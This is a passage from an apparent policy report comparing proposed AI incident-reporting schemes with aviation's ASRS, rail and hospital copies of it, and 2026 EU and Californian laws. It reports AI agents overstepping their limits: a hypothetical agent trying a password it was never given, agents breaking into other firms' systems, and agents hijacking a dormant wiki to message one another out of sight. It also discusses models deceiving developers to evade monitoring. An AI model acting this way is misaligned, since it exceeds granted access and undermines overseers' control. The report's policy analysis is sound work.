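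Under CSET's design, the classification depends on what the agent could have done if the login had worked. *AI Incidents* (Dixon and Frase, 2025) lists four kinds of harm: injury; disruption of critical infrastructure; violations of human rights or of laws that protect fundamental, labour and intellectual property rights; and harm to property, communities or the environment. A customer database contains personal details, so a successful login could have violated people's privacy. Because the access control blocked the login, the attempt would probably count as a near miss, which the company must report.

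The manager could still avoid mandatory reporting by classifying the event as a hazard, which CSET thought more suitable for voluntary reporting. Dixon and Frase write that a near miss carries an imminent potential for harm, while a hazard carries only a reasonable probability of it. He could argue that the agent never came close to the data and that the real problem was a stray password, and nobody outside the company would know enough to challenge him.

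He would have even less trouble under SAFE. The database belongs to his own company, the agent breached no confidential information, and it made only one attempt, three days before anybody suspected anything. The event therefore matches none of the three kinds of incident that members must always report. It could still be one of the "certain near misses", but the company would decide that first.

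This argument would not arise under the NIST hub, because the OECD's definition of a hazard includes both the near miss and the stray password. The engineer could report the event without deciding which it was.

The Centre's plan is the hardest to apply. Shaffer Shane listed "misaligned agents" among the problems DSIT could not see, and an agent that uses a password it was never given is a fair example. But the one reporting system he described in any detail was for the government's own AI. If a benefits department had been testing the same agent, the department might have had to report the login attempt. The legal duty the Centre proposed in 2025 would cover private companies, but only for serious security incidents, and a refused login is unlikely to qualify.

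The company wants to keep quiet, so whether the engineer can report alone matters more than whether the company has a duty to report. Of the five designs, only the NIST hub clearly lets her do so. Robusto named whistleblowers among the hub's intended users, and Croxton and colleagues noted that people at OpenAI and Google had already come forward when they believed their employers were acting unsafely.

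CSET's voluntary channel is open to individuals, but Dixon and Frase meant it for incidents that the mandatory rules do not cover. If the login was a near miss, the rules cover it, and the engineer would be accusing her employer of breaking the law. That is much riskier than describing a technical fault, and neither brief explains who would handle the accusation. She would have a clearer right to use the channel if the manager was correct and the event was only a hazard. The UNESCO definition of an AI actor that Dixon and Frase cite includes individual engineers, so a law that carelessly copied it could put the duty to report on her personally.

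Jeanmarie told Basu that The Future Society's database would encourage companies to share incidents "rather than pushing incidents under the carpet". Companies could still hide near misses, since reporting them would be voluntary, and Jeanmarie did not mention a channel for employees. Under SAFE, the engineer would have to persuade her employer to file. In Britain, she could post about the login online, where both the Centre's Loss of Control Observatory and her manager might find it.

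SAFE would collect the best evidence. The agent's prompts, the trace of its steps and the credentials it used would show where it found the password and why it tried the database. The company would have four business days to send a first report, which would be due on Friday if they ran from the attempt, or the following Wednesday if they ran from when the attempt was discovered. CSET's form has a place for existing safeguards, where the company would enter the access control, but it doesn't request a log of what the agent did on Monday night.

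An engineer acting alone probably could not supply such evidence, because company rules are likely to forbid her from taking the logs home. The hub's short form would let her report without them. Hub staff could then ask the company for the logs, but it could refuse, and the request might reveal that someone had spoken to the hub. The hub would therefore receive reports from people whose companies were unwilling to report, but it might lack the good evidence that SAFE would get from willing companies.

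Unlike a literal copy of ASRS, the hub also comes with a ban on retaliation, which she could rely on if the manager guessed that she had reported the login and fired her. Both versions of the proposal extend the ban to former employers, so it would still protect her if she resigned first. However, the ban applies only to reports of "credible" threats or dangers, and the company would point out that its access control had worked. If hub staff did find the threat credible, they could share it with the leaders of the Commerce, Homeland Security and Defense departments, and more people might then accidentally reveal her identity.

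The public could learn something useful from the hub even without technical details. Croxton and colleagues wanted only government agencies to see sensitive system specifications, but another company doesn't need those to search its old files for passwords. Under CSET's design, the most informative public account would come from the investigation board, which would examine only "significant" incidents and would find it hard to justify investigating one refused login.

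### If one fact were different

If the access control fails, the agent gets into the live database and alters payment records, and 3,000 customers pay twice. The company can no longer assume the incident will stay private, because some customers will complain.

This would affect the literal copy of ASRS more than it would affect any of the AI designs. ASRS excludes accidents, so if the copy treated double billing as an accident, the staff would send the engineer's report to investigators and the regulator with her name on it, and the regulator could use it as evidence. Reporting through this channel, which was fairly safe for her on Thursday, would now be risky. The rule-writers would need to define an AI "accident" carefully and tell engineers the definition before they filed.

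Under CSET's design, the manager could no longer call the event a hazard. The company would have to report it as an incident, and the board might investigate. SAFE would probably require a report too, since the agent had got into confidential customer records. If it were credible that the data had been exposed, the company would also have to tell its customers within 72 hours.

The result under The Future Society's design might not change. Double billing is not among Jeanmarie's examples of events that companies must report, so it would presumably be an operational failure, which the company need not report. The Centre's 2025 duty would probably not apply either, though it might if the same agent had damaged an electricity supplier's billing system badly enough to interrupt service. Reporting to the NIST hub would remain voluntary. The engineer could more easily show that the danger was credible,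 but the company would have more to fear if hub staff shared the report with the Federal Trade Commission.

Suppose the login fails as before, but the engineer herself had left the password in the file. ASRS was built for this situation, but she has no licence to lose, so a waiver would help her little. She is afraid of losing her job, and a literal copy of ASRS would not protect her from that.

The hub's ban on retaliation would forbid the company from firing her for making the report, but the company could say it had fired her for leaving the password in the file. She would then have to prove that this was a pretext. A promise from the employer not to punish honest mistakes would help her more, but none of the five designs calls for one.

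SAFE's evidence rules could make her position worse. Members must preserve the identities and credentials that an agent used, so the records might lead to her account. The company would still have to report the event if she caused it by mistake, since intent does not affect whether an event is reportable. Her name might mean little to SAFE's analysts, but her employer would have it too. CSET's form has a place for weak governance and other human factors, which a company might use to blame one careless engineer. The answers for The Future Society and the Centre do not change, because neither outline distinguishes between a witness and the person at fault.

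In the last variation, the agent is already on sale, because an outside user could not see an internal test. A customer who runs a small accounting firm gives it some invoices to sort. The agent instead tries to log in to her payroll system, and her access control stops it. She has no employer who might punish her and no reason to keep the event secret, so the seller's wish for secrecy matters much less.

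The hub would take her report, since Croxton and colleagues wanted it open to the public. CSET's citizen channel would probably take it too, on a short form covering what happened, which system was involved and the circumstances. Dixon and Frase wrote that the public should be able to report harm they had experienced. She has experienced none, but the 2025 brief counts near misses as incidents unless otherwise noted. A literal copy of ASRS might turn her away, because ASRS is for people who work in aviation and she is only a customer.

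She is not a member of SAFE, though the seller might be. The agent has now tried, though it failed, to enter somebody else's system, so the event is much closer to the draft's first category. If the event counted, SAFE's rules would require the seller to send its records to the exchange and, if the incident had affected her firm, to notify the firm. The Future Society's outline does not mention users. The Centre's summary does not say whether DSIT would take reports from the public, but the Observatory might notice if the customer complained online. She could describe what happened on her computer, but only the seller could explain why the agent did it.

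### How much of ASRS each design kept

The table compares the five designs with the eight features of ASRS, judging each mainly by how it would treat a near miss.

| Feature of ASRS | CSET | Centre for Long-Term Resilience (2024) | NIST hub | The Future Society | SAFE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary reporting | Dropped | Not stated | Kept | Kept | Changed: only joining is optional |
| Individuals report what they did or saw | Changed: mostly companies | Not stated | Kept, with companies added | Not stated | Changed: mostly companies |
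| Near misses and hazards, not accidents | Changed: harm as well | Changed: mostly harm | Changed: harm as well | Changed: harm as well | Changed: harm as well |
| Operator without enforcement power | Not stated | Changed: a ministry | Kept | Not stated | Changed: an industry body |
| Confidentiality and removal of names | Not stated | Not stated | Changed: staff may keep names | Not stated | Changed: companies may publish reports |
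| Limited immunity | Dropped | Not stated | Dropped | Not stated | Dropped |
| Experts read every report | Changed: a board for significant incidents | Not stated | Changed: follow-up on credible threats | Not stated | Changed: analysts study logs too |
| Public lessons | Changed: mainly the board's findings | Changed: perhaps for government systems | Kept, in less detail | Not stated | Changed: where appropriate |

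The Centre's 2025 proposal would change its first entry to "dropped" for serious security incidents. Some other entries are debatable. For instance, CSET would still accept voluntary reports of hazards, but it dropped the voluntary principle for near misses, which make up much of what NASA collects.

Voluntary reporting is the most widely kept feature of ASRS, but only two designs keep it intact. The designs agree more on what to collect. CSET, the NIST hub, The Future Society and SAFE all ask for at least some near misses, which suggests that their designers adopted the central idea of ASRS, learning from events that did no harm, even though they took little else from it. But all five designs would also collect events in which people were hurt or lost something. Aviation could separate near misses from accidents because the NTSB was already investigating crashes when NASA opened ASRS. AI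 has no such board, so the designers gave both jobs to one system.

That decision probably helps explain why none of the five designs offers limited immunity. A government can grant a company immunity for a refused login without wronging anybody, but customers who were charged twice would reasonably object to immunity for the double charge. A scheme that takes both kinds of report needs either two sets of rules or one set strict enough for the worst cases. Shrishak's 2023 proposal for a near-miss database did include immunity, and in outline it is still closer to ASRS than any of these later designs.

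Immunity would make little difference to the engineer who only noticed the login. It might matter more to her manager, who has no reason to report under the current terms.

CSET, the Centre and SAFE borrowed more from accident investigation than from ASRS. CSET wanted a board like the NTSB. Digital Watch's *CLTR urges UK government to create formal system for managing AI misuse* compared the Centre's proposed hub to Britain's Air Accidents Investigation Branch. SAFE took confidentiality from ASRS, but its rules on preserving evidence and its preliminary public reports are closer to crash investigators' methods. These methods suit the version of the story in which 3,000 people pay twice, because everybody knows something went wrong and the difficulty is finding out why. They are much less useful for the refused login, which investigators can study only if the company tells them.

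The Future Society's plan has too little detail to count as an adaptation of either model, because Jeanmarie's outline omits nearly everything that persuades pilots to report incidents to NASA.

Of the five designs, only the NIST hub recognisably adapts ASRS as a whole. It keeps four of the eight features and adds a ban on retaliation, which suits AI engineers better than a waiver designed for people with licences. Congress could close the gaps in the hub's confidentiality, but no law would hide the engineer's identity from a manager who already knows she was the one who read the logs.

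## What happened when other industries copied the aviation system

Nobody has built the NIST hub, so there is no direct evidence on whether AI engineers would use it. The closest evidence comes from American railways, Veterans Affairs hospitals and computer security, where people copied ASRS or tried to.

### Railways, where the employer has to agree

The Federal Railroad Administration, which regulates railway safety, modelled its Confidential Close Call Reporting System (C3RS) on ASRS. The programme began as a pilot in 2007, eventually covered four railroads, and became permanent in 2014. NASA has processed the reports since 2010, much as it does for ASRS.

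Anyone who works in aviation can submit a report to NASA, but a railroad worker can use C3RS only if the employer has signed an agreement with the regulator and any union involved. NASA sends the de-identified report to a peer review team of managers, union representatives and federal inspectors, who look for the cause and recommend a remedy. This arrangement gets reports to people who can fix the problem, but it also lets a railroad exclude its whole workforce by refusing to sign.

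Norfolk Southern signed a one-year trial agreement in February 2024. If one of its train drivers speeds through a temporary speed restriction and nobody notices, the Federal Railroad Administration's *Confidential Close Call Reporting System Pilot Program Implementing Memorandum of Understanding* (2024) gives him 48 hours to report it. If NASA accepts the report, the company may not discipline him, the regulator may not penalize him or the company, and he keeps his certificate, even if a manager later finds the speeding in the locomotive's recorder.

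He would lose this protection if the event had injured someone, released hazardous material, caused damage above a set amount, or involved a crime or a wilful violation. Even then, neither the company nor the regulator could use his report against him. ASRS does not bind airlines, so on paper this driver is better protected than a pilot who writes to NASA. However, the agreement states that C3RS is not a whistleblower programme, and reporting a close call gives him no rights under the federal law that protects railway whistleblowers.

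Few railroads have been willing to make such a promise. GAO's *Better Communication of Safety Information Could Improve the Close Call System* (2022), an audit for Congress, found that 23 of nearly 800 railroads were taking part in August 2022. They employed about 27,000 people, or 23 per cent of potentially eligible workers. None of the seven Class I railroads, the largest freight companies, had joined. C3RS had collected about 17,500 reports in all, fewer than ASRS now receives in two months.

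GAO asked 14 railroads why they had not joined the scheme. Ten, including all seven Class I companies, said they had their own reporting systems. Six disliked the limits on discipline, and three of those worried that workers would report incidents only to escape punishment. Five complained about delay, because NASA holds each report for at least 30 days to protect the reporter. Five doubted that the scheme was confidential. One Class I company feared that a federal inspector on the review team might use what he heard there when inspecting the railroad later.

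In February 2023, a Norfolk Southern train carrying hazardous chemicals derailed at East Palestine, Ohio. The following month, Jefferies (2023), the head of the railroads' trade association, told the Transportation Secretary that all seven Class I companies had agreed to join the rail industry's reporting system. Norfolk Southern's trial covered about 1,000 workers in three places, according to the Federal Railroad Administration (2024). BNSF started a trial for train dispatchers, according to its Business Wire announcement. But CBS News' *Railroad companies fail to join safety program after toxic Ohio derailment* reported that none of the seven had fully joined two and a half years after the derailment. A federal working group on the terms had also disbanded.

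Repeat violations were one point of dispute. The trade association wanted railroads to be able to discipline a worker who reported the same violation more than once in five years, and told Fortune (2024) that a similar aviation hotline allowed this. If it meant ASRS, it was mistaken. The FAA's five-year condition counts violations the agency has found, not reports, and does not govern discipline by airlines. Norfolk Southern's agreement includes a compromise for events that managers have to be told about anyway. It protects a worker the first two times they report the same kind of violation during the trial, but not the third.

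### Did the railways become safer?

*Confidential Close Call Reporting System (C3RS) Lessons Learned Evaluation* (Ranney, Davey and colleagues, 2019) studied the four pilot sites over 12 years and found fewer derailments at three sites, fewer injuries at one, fewer disciplinary hearings at two and a better safety culture at all four. Derailments caused by human error fell 41 per cent at one site. At another, derailments fell 30 per cent and injuries 18 per cent in periods when workers used the scheme heavily.

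These results are encouraging, but comparing busy and quiet periods cannot show that the reports made the difference, because good managers might both encourage reports and prevent derailments. Some of the percentages also come from small numbers. In a presentation for the regulator, Reilly (2017) listed a 31 per cent fall in derailments at a railroad's largest yard, or an estimated 1.4 fewer a year. That implies a drop from about 4.5 derailments a year to about 3, which could well be chance. Two of the four pilot railroads, Union Pacific and Canadian Pacific, later left the scheme, and a former participant told GAO that close calls had not seemed to decrease.

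A later evaluation of the whole programme, *Evaluating Processes, Outcomes, and Sustainability for FRA's Confidential Close Call Reporting System* (Multer, Safar and colleagues, 2024), was less positive. It found that participating railroads had lower accident rates than others in some cases, but not consistently, and it could not separate the effect of C3RS from that of other safety measures. Of 232 changes that railroads had made in response to reports, about 44 per cent were administrative, such as new procedures or training, and only 16 per cent were changes to equipment or engineering.

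Many reports contained too little detail to explain the incident. GAO heard of one that read "I was speeding". NASA reaches only 50 to 60 per cent of the workers it tries to call back, partly because the call comes from an unknown number. NASA takes 30 to 90 days to process a report, although it can warn a railroad about an urgent hazard within about five days.

Workers also needed time to trust the scheme. The Federal Railroad Administration's *Formative Evaluation of a Class I Railroad C3RS Pilot Demonstration* (2026) describes a trial at three terminals where employees doubted they would be safe from discipline. The company had ended earlier safety initiatives after a year, and this trial was also due to last a year. At one terminal, the review team corrected some outdated terminology but did not propose correcting it at other terminals, although its members agreed that they probably had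 the same problem. United Airlines had similarly warned only its own pilots in 1974.

Metro-North, a commuter railroad serving New York, had better results. It appointed a manager to run the scheme and let every employee see the de-identified data, and it now receives more reports than it did before the pandemic. Across the whole programme, reports had not returned to their 2018 peak by May 2024, even though more railroads were taking part. A scheme that depends on managers can also end when they leave. Multer and colleagues saw one railroad withdraw after its senior management changed.

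### NASA's reporting system for veterans' hospitals

The Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) runs a national network of hospitals for military veterans. In May 2000 it signed an agreement with NASA to create the Patient Safety Reporting System (Connell, 2002, *The NASA/VA Collaboration to Improve Patient Safety*). The system was rolled out to most VA facilities in March 2002, according to a NASA announcement carried by SpaceNews.

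Hospital staff could report near misses and ideas for improvement. Unlike pilots, they could also report events in which someone died or was injured. NASA removed details that identified people or hospitals. According to the form NASA gave staff, the VA's legal protection for these reports did not cover crimes, deliberately unsafe acts or suspected abuse of patients.

The VA already had its own reporting system, and the NASA scheme was an extra channel. The VA National Center for Patient Safety's *Confidential Reporting Systems* explains that the VA gave close calls the same scrutiny as events that harmed patients, because close calls may be 3 to 300 times more common. A nurse who trusted her hospital therefore had little reason to write to NASA. Removing the hospital's name from a NASA report also made it less useful to the VA. Other hospitals could still learn that a drug label was confusing,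 but the VA would have found it harder to correct a fault on a particular ward.

There is little public information on how many reports NASA received from VA staff or why the arrangement ended. By 2023 VA and military hospitals were pooling reports of errors and near misses in an internal system, which the Defense Health Agency's *Joint Patient Safety Reporting* (2023) describes. The scheme's current website, NASA's *Patient Safety Reporting System*, offers the service to private and federal hospitals. The VA may have decided it did not need an outside channel, or it may have wanted to save money. Without figures or an evaluation, the scheme is weak evidence on whether the ASRS model can work in medicine.

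### The Cyber Safety Reporting System

A company that explains how hackers got in may help its customers sue it. In *That Was Close! Reward Reporting of Cybersecurity "Near Misses"*, Bair, Bellovin and colleagues (2018) argued that fear of lawsuits and regulators keeps organisations from learning from one another's security failures. They proposed a Cyber Safety Reporting System modelled on aviation's.

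The 2017 draft of *That Was Close!* considers requiring companies to report attacks and submit to investigations. This would produce better data and make companies bear more of the cost that weak security imposes on others, but the draft says a mandate would be difficult to introduce and might cost more than it was worth. It instead proposes a voluntary scheme in which organisations would report attacks and near misses to a neutral party, possibly in return for some incentive. Researchers and companies could then study which defences worked.

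They concentrated on near misses partly because a company is harder to keep anonymous than a pilot. A report about a landing at Chicago could come from any of the many pilots who landed there that day, but a report about a large data breach may fit only one company. A company reveals less about itself by describing an attack that it stopped. Focusing on near misses also avoids much of the liability problem, since a failed attack seldom causes losses that customers could sue over.

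The problem remains for attacks that succeed, because the 2022 law on cyberattacks protects only reports to the government and would not cover those sent to a private neutral party.

The system does not appear to have been built. Adam Shostack, who co-wrote the proposal for it, later helped lead a 2021 Harvard workshop, with Steven Bellovin as an adviser. *Learning from Cyber Incidents* (Knake, Shostack and Wheeler, 2021) reports on the workshop's discussions, which again took aviation as the model but focused on how the country could investigate cyber incidents. That is closer to the NTSB's work than to NASA's.

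The history of ASRS and its copies suggests five conditions that a version for AI would need to meet.

### A penalty that someone can waive

AI engineers have no licence that a regulator could agree not to take away, and they are more likely to fear losing their jobs. Railways address that fear by having the employer promise not to punish people who report. An AI company could put the same promise in its employment contracts. This would protect the engineer who left a password in an old file, which none of the five AI designs would do. In return, a regulator with the power to fine the company could waive the fine.

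But most employers may choose not to join. The large freight railroads stayed out for years, even though unions were urging them to join and they could have received relief from federal penalties. AI companies face hardly any union pressure, and relief from fines is worth less to a company that mainly fears lawsuits.

Legislators could make companies take part. *AAR Gives Railway Safety Act the Cold Shoulder* describes a bill, introduced in February 2026, that would require Amtrak and the Class I railroads to join C3RS for two years. Their employees could still choose whether to report. An AI law could similarly require developers to join a scheme and promise not to punish employees who report. Each engineer would still be free to decide whether to report, so Reynard's objection to compulsory reports would not apply.

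Lawmakers could also ban retaliation. TSS Colorado's *Artificial intelligence workers may get special protections in Colorado* describes a state bill to protect employees who report that a product under development could harm the public. Opponents feared it would lead to large lawsuits. Like the NIST hub's ban, the bill would protect an employee less if she were reporting her own mistake.

### Enough people to hide among

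Under Norfolk Southern's agreement, NASA must remove details that would narrow a report's possible writers to one or two people. If it cannot hide the writer's identity, it does not pass the report on. Review teams at very small railroads told Multer and colleagues that managers could still often recognise the writer from the time of day or the type of job.

An unusual event can identify an AI company and even the team involved, although a leading developer employs far more people than a small railroad. Only a handful of developers, for example, could have reported that an unreleased model escaped a test and broke into another firm's servers. Under the railway rule, NASA might have to withhold that report altogether. Other developers would most want to hear about the most novel failures, but reports of these would often be the hardest to anonymize.

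The prospects for anonymity are better among the many companies that use AI agents without developing the models. Any of them could have an agent that finds a password and tries to use it, so a published account of such an incident need not reveal who reported it. The reporting system's operator could also wait a few months before publishing, or combine several similar cases into one article.

The Federal Railroad Administration has tried a joint review team for small railroads, with members from outside the companies. If an AI scheme did the same, outsiders could review an engineer's report without her manager reading it. Her manager might still recognise her from a published version, so the scheme's operator might sometimes have to publish the lesson without describing the incident.

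### People with a stake in safety

Pilots and train crews can die in the accidents they help to prevent, but AI engineers are rarely in physical danger from their own products. The person a biased screening tool turns away is usually a stranger to the engineers who built it. Engineers may also own shares in their company and lose money if its failures become public.

Current and former AI workers took a greater risk than filing a confidential report when they publicly criticised their own industry in the 2024 "right to warn" letter. Engineers also have a practical reason to share what they know, because many use the same models and testing tools and could run into the same problems.

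Even a strong personal stake does not guarantee that people will file reports. One passenger railroad that joined C3RS in 2019 had received only five reports by February 2022. Its managers partly blamed poor communication with the contractor that supplied its staff. The operators of an AI scheme would have to explain it to contractors as well as employees. They would also have to accept reports from individuals, because an engineer who wanted to report a problem could not do so through an exchange open only to companies, as SAFE largely would be.

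### Experts who can understand the reports

NASA has rail specialists who read reports and question workers, but local knowledge still helps. In the three-terminal trial, review team members knew the tracks and the operations, so they could sometimes work out why an event happened from a very short account.

The operator of an AI incident reporting system would need people who understand model training, computer security and the fields in which customers use the products. The people who know a leading model best usually work for its developer. If they joined the operator for a year or two and then went back, people filing reports might doubt their independence.

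Still, NIST's tests of unreleased models show that the government can assemble people with much of this expertise. The operator could also bring in outside specialists for unfamiliar cases, as railway review teams are allowed to do. Multer and colleagues suggested that NASA use AI to pick out urgent railway reports, and similar software could help the operator search long logs. With enough money, expertise is probably the easiest condition to meet, although experts could not make up for logs that a company refused to share.

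### A reason not to stay silent

A Norfolk Southern train driver who exceeds the speed limit knows that a manager may later check the locomotive's recorder. He is protected only if he has already reported the event.

AI agents also leave detailed records, but the company usually owns them, so neither the manager nor the engineer in the billing example risked anything by keeping quiet. In aviation, by contrast, the FAA can obtain evidence without the pilot's help.

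Outsiders do discover some AI failures, as Hugging Face did. To find near misses inside a company, legislators could require developers to keep their agents' logs and let inspectors examine a sample. A company that hid an event would then risk getting caught, so a promise of leniency for reporting it first would be worth more.

Monitoring can also leave workers with too few mistakes they can safely report. Norfolk Southern's agreement denies protection when a supervisor sees a violation as it happens, or when the automatic train-control system intervenes, provided that the company tells the worker promptly. As such technology spreads, drivers are protected for fewer of the mistakes they might report. An AI law would need to protect engineers who describe an event that the company's software has already flagged, because the log may record what the AI agent did but not why somebody gave it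 access.

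## What governments had adopted by late 2026

By December 2026 the European Union, California and New York had all passed laws that make some AI companies report serious incidents to the authorities. None copies ASRS. The European and Californian duties, which are the most detailed, are closer to the mandatory channel in CSET's design. Neither gives a company immunity for reporting, and in both places the report can reach the officials who would seek a penalty.

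| | EU, high-risk systems | EU, most powerful general-purpose models | California |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule | AI Act, Article 73 | AI Act, Article 55, and a code of practice | SB 53 |
| Who must report | Companies that put the system on the market | Providers of models with "systemic risk" | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations |
| Deadline | 15 days; 10 after a death; 2 for critical infrastructure | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under the code | 15 days; 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger |
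| Recipient | A national regulator or the EU's AI Office | The AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | The state's Office of Emergency Services |
| Start date | August 2026, at least formally | August 2025, with enforcement from August 2026 | January 2026 |

### Article 73 and its missing companies

High-risk systems under the AI Act include software that filters job applications or decides who gets a public benefit. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up text of the law, gives four results that make an incident "serious":

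- death or serious harm to someone's health;
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- a breach of EU rules that protect fundamental rights;
- serious harm to property or the environment.

The third item covers discrimination. CSET had feared that a scheme limited to tangible harm would miss it. If an algorithm like the one in Arkansas wrongly cut Europeans' home care, its maker would probably have to report the error, but only after somebody had noticed it. The list excludes near misses, because an incident counts only if the system led to one of the four results.

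A company may send an incomplete first report and finish it later. It must then investigate, and it may not alter the system in a way that could hide the cause until it has told the authorities. Air accident investigators protect wreckage for the same reason. The regulator must take appropriate measures within seven days of the company's report, so it could hardly promise, as NASA can, to use reports only for learning.

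Article 73 may not bind anyone yet. In July 2026 the EU postponed most of its rules on high-risk systems because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* moved the start to December 2027 for uses such as recruitment and public benefits, and to August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The postponement does not include Article 73, which has therefore applied since 2 August 2026, but it does include Article 6, which determines which systems are high-risk. Until Article 6 applies, a company could argue that it has no high-risk system to report on.

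The same regulation lets companies keep selling, without additional obligations, a type of system already on the market at the start date, as long as the design stays the same. A recruitment tool launched in November 2027 might therefore remain exempt from the reporting duty for years.

The guidance is late too. The Act told the Commission, the EU's executive, to issue it by August 2025, but the Commission was still consulting on a draft that autumn. The Commission wanted its approach to fit with the OECD's incident monitor and common reporting framework, according to its *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template*. The European Office of Cyprus' *Supporting the implementation of the AI Act with clear guidelines* listed the guidance among the documents the Commission would develop during 2026.

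The July amendments also changed who receives some reports. A company that builds a high-risk system on its own general-purpose model will usually report to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces the Act on such models. For these systems, the AI Office can inspect premises, demand documents and impose fines. It may use what it collects in such an investigation only for the purposes of the AI Act. This limit loosely resembles the FAA's ban on using ASRS reports, but the AI Office can still punish breaches of the AI Act itself, which would worry the company most.

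### The duty on general-purpose models

Article 55 is the part of the EU system that companies have already had to use. It requires providers of the most powerful models to track, document and report serious incidents, along with possible remedies, according to the text quoted in act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. The Commission has published a form for these reports and has said that filing one is not an admission of wrongdoing. act legal compares this to European data-breach law, under which a report does not automatically lead to a sanction. The Commission's statement gives companies some legal reassurance, but far less than a promise to waive penalties would.

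A voluntary code of practice for companies sets out the details. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025), signatories must explain the chain of events, the model's part in it and the root cause. They send updates every four weeks until they resolve the incident, then a final report within 60 days of resolving it.

Signatories must also look for incidents in news reports, research papers and incident databases, so McGregor's archive of press stories now has a use in European regulation. They must give users, other developers and third parties a clear way to report incidents, but those reports go to the company, which is the arrangement CSET wanted to avoid.

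Anyone with grounds to think a company has broken the EU AI Act may complain to a national regulator instead of telling the company. Since November 2025 the AI Office has also run an encrypted whistleblower tool, which accepts anonymous reports and lets officials send follow-up questions. These questions are the closest European equivalent to NASA's callbacks to people who file ASRS reports. But the tool is meant for suspected breaches of the law and sends reports straight to the enforcer, so an engineer would have little reason to use it to describe her own honest mistake.

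The EU AI Act is dated 13 June 2024, the same month the Federation of American Scientists and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience published their proposals, so neither proposal could have shaped the Act's original reporting duties.

### OpenAI and the AI Office

The AI Office gained the power to enforce the rules for general-purpose AI on 2 August 2026. Three weeks later it sent companies its first formal requests for information, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. By then OpenAI had told the office about the break-in at Hugging Face.

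OpenAI was slower to disclose another incident. In the spring of 2026 its agents had taken over a dormant German wiki and used it to send one another messages. The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* relays a Reuters report that the company's leaders had known for weeks and kept it hidden while they dealt with the Hugging Face break-in. OpenAI said the break-in had security consequences for another company, whereas the wiki incident had looked to it like a research finding. It also said that neither it nor the AI community had a clear standard for reporting misalignment, meaning cases where a model pursues aims its developers did not intend.

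The Next Web pointed out that OpenAI had signed the code of practice, which sets reporting deadlines that run from when a company learns of an incident, including five days for a serious cybersecurity breach. OpenAI still had a point, because the deadlines help only once a company has decided that an event is a serious incident. The manager in the billing example could have made a similar argument about the refused login.

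OpenAI eventually filed a report on the wiki. A Commission spokesman confirmed this in The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* but would not say when the report had arrived, so outsiders cannot tell whether it was on time. He added that incident reports are "not just a tick-box". In a third case, the RubyGems incident, OpenAI had not sent a formal report when a Commission spokesperson spoke to Euractiv, though the AI Office knew about the incident and was in contact with the company. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* notes that the law is not entirely clear about how serious an incident must be to require a report.

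Constantin (2026), in *AI must remain under human direction*, says that lawyers also disagree about how far the Act reaches. Bastians and Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, argue that the Hugging Face break-in was reportable but that future incidents may not be. One likely difficulty is an exemption for research, testing and development before a product goes on the market. The exemption does not cover tests in real-world conditions, but it is hard to say whether an internal test that accidentally reaches the real world counts as one. The refused login in the billing example would more clearly fall outside the law, since it happened in an internal test and did no harm.

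By October the AI Office was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over agents that had hacked other firms. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) describes this as the first test of the rules. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that in November the Commission asked both companies for more information, including how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed. The duty to report incidents had by then existed for 15 months.

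The Future Society and two other groups made a related complaint in an open letter to EU leaders, which Uuk also summarises. They wrote that the most demanding obligations depend on companies' own declarations, and they wanted the EU to build the capacity to check those declarations.

### California's four incidents

SB 53, which California's governor signed in September 2025, is the only law here with clear evidence of where its ideas came from. A California State Senate press release says the bill drew on the recommendations of the state's expert working group and lists mandatory incident reporting among the results, but it does not credit any of the think-tank designs.

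The legislature chose a much narrower set of events than the experts' "adverse event reporting" might suggest. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025*, a copy of the enacted text in an online collection of AI laws, defines a "critical safety incident" as any of the following:

- somebody gains unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), or alters or steals them, and this causes death or injury;
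- a "catastrophic risk" materialises and does harm;
- a developer loses control of a model, causing death or injury;
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

A catastrophic risk is one that could contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve a model that gives expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, commits a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evades its developer's or user's control.

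Under the first item, the theft of a leading model is reportable only if someone gets hurt. The fourth item is the most relevant to near-miss reporting because it requires no harm. It excludes behaviour in tests designed to provoke deception, so developers can run those tests without filing a report each time. But the developer decides whether a case of deception shows a materially higher risk, and outsiders will rarely know enough to dispute that decision.

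Nobody appears to have been injured in the Hugging Face break-in, so the fourth item is probably the most likely to cover it. Whether it does would depend on what OpenAI's test was meant to elicit and whether the agents had deceived the company.

SB 53 covers developers' internal use of their models, which the EU's rules may not cover because of their testing exemption. The reporting form includes a question about whether an incident involved internal use, and developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also send regular summaries of the catastrophic risks from that use. Ortega's proposed duty, by contrast, would begin only at a model's public release.

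The short form asks for the date, the reason the event qualifies, a plain description and whether the model was in internal use. An engineer could complete it in minutes, but it doesn't ask for any of the logs that SAFE's members would have to keep. Members of the public may also use the form, which gives California something like CSET's citizen channel. The Office of Emergency Services must review developers' reports but can choose whether to review those from the public.

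### An office that cannot fine

The Office of Emergency Services cannot impose a penalty under SB 53. Only the state's Attorney General may sue, for up to $1 million per violation and only against the larger developers, although smaller frontier developers must also report. On paper this resembles the division between NASA and the FAA, but the office may pass reports to the governor, the legislature, the federal government and other state agencies, whereas NASA would have to remove the names first. No clause bars the Attorney General from using a company's report against it.

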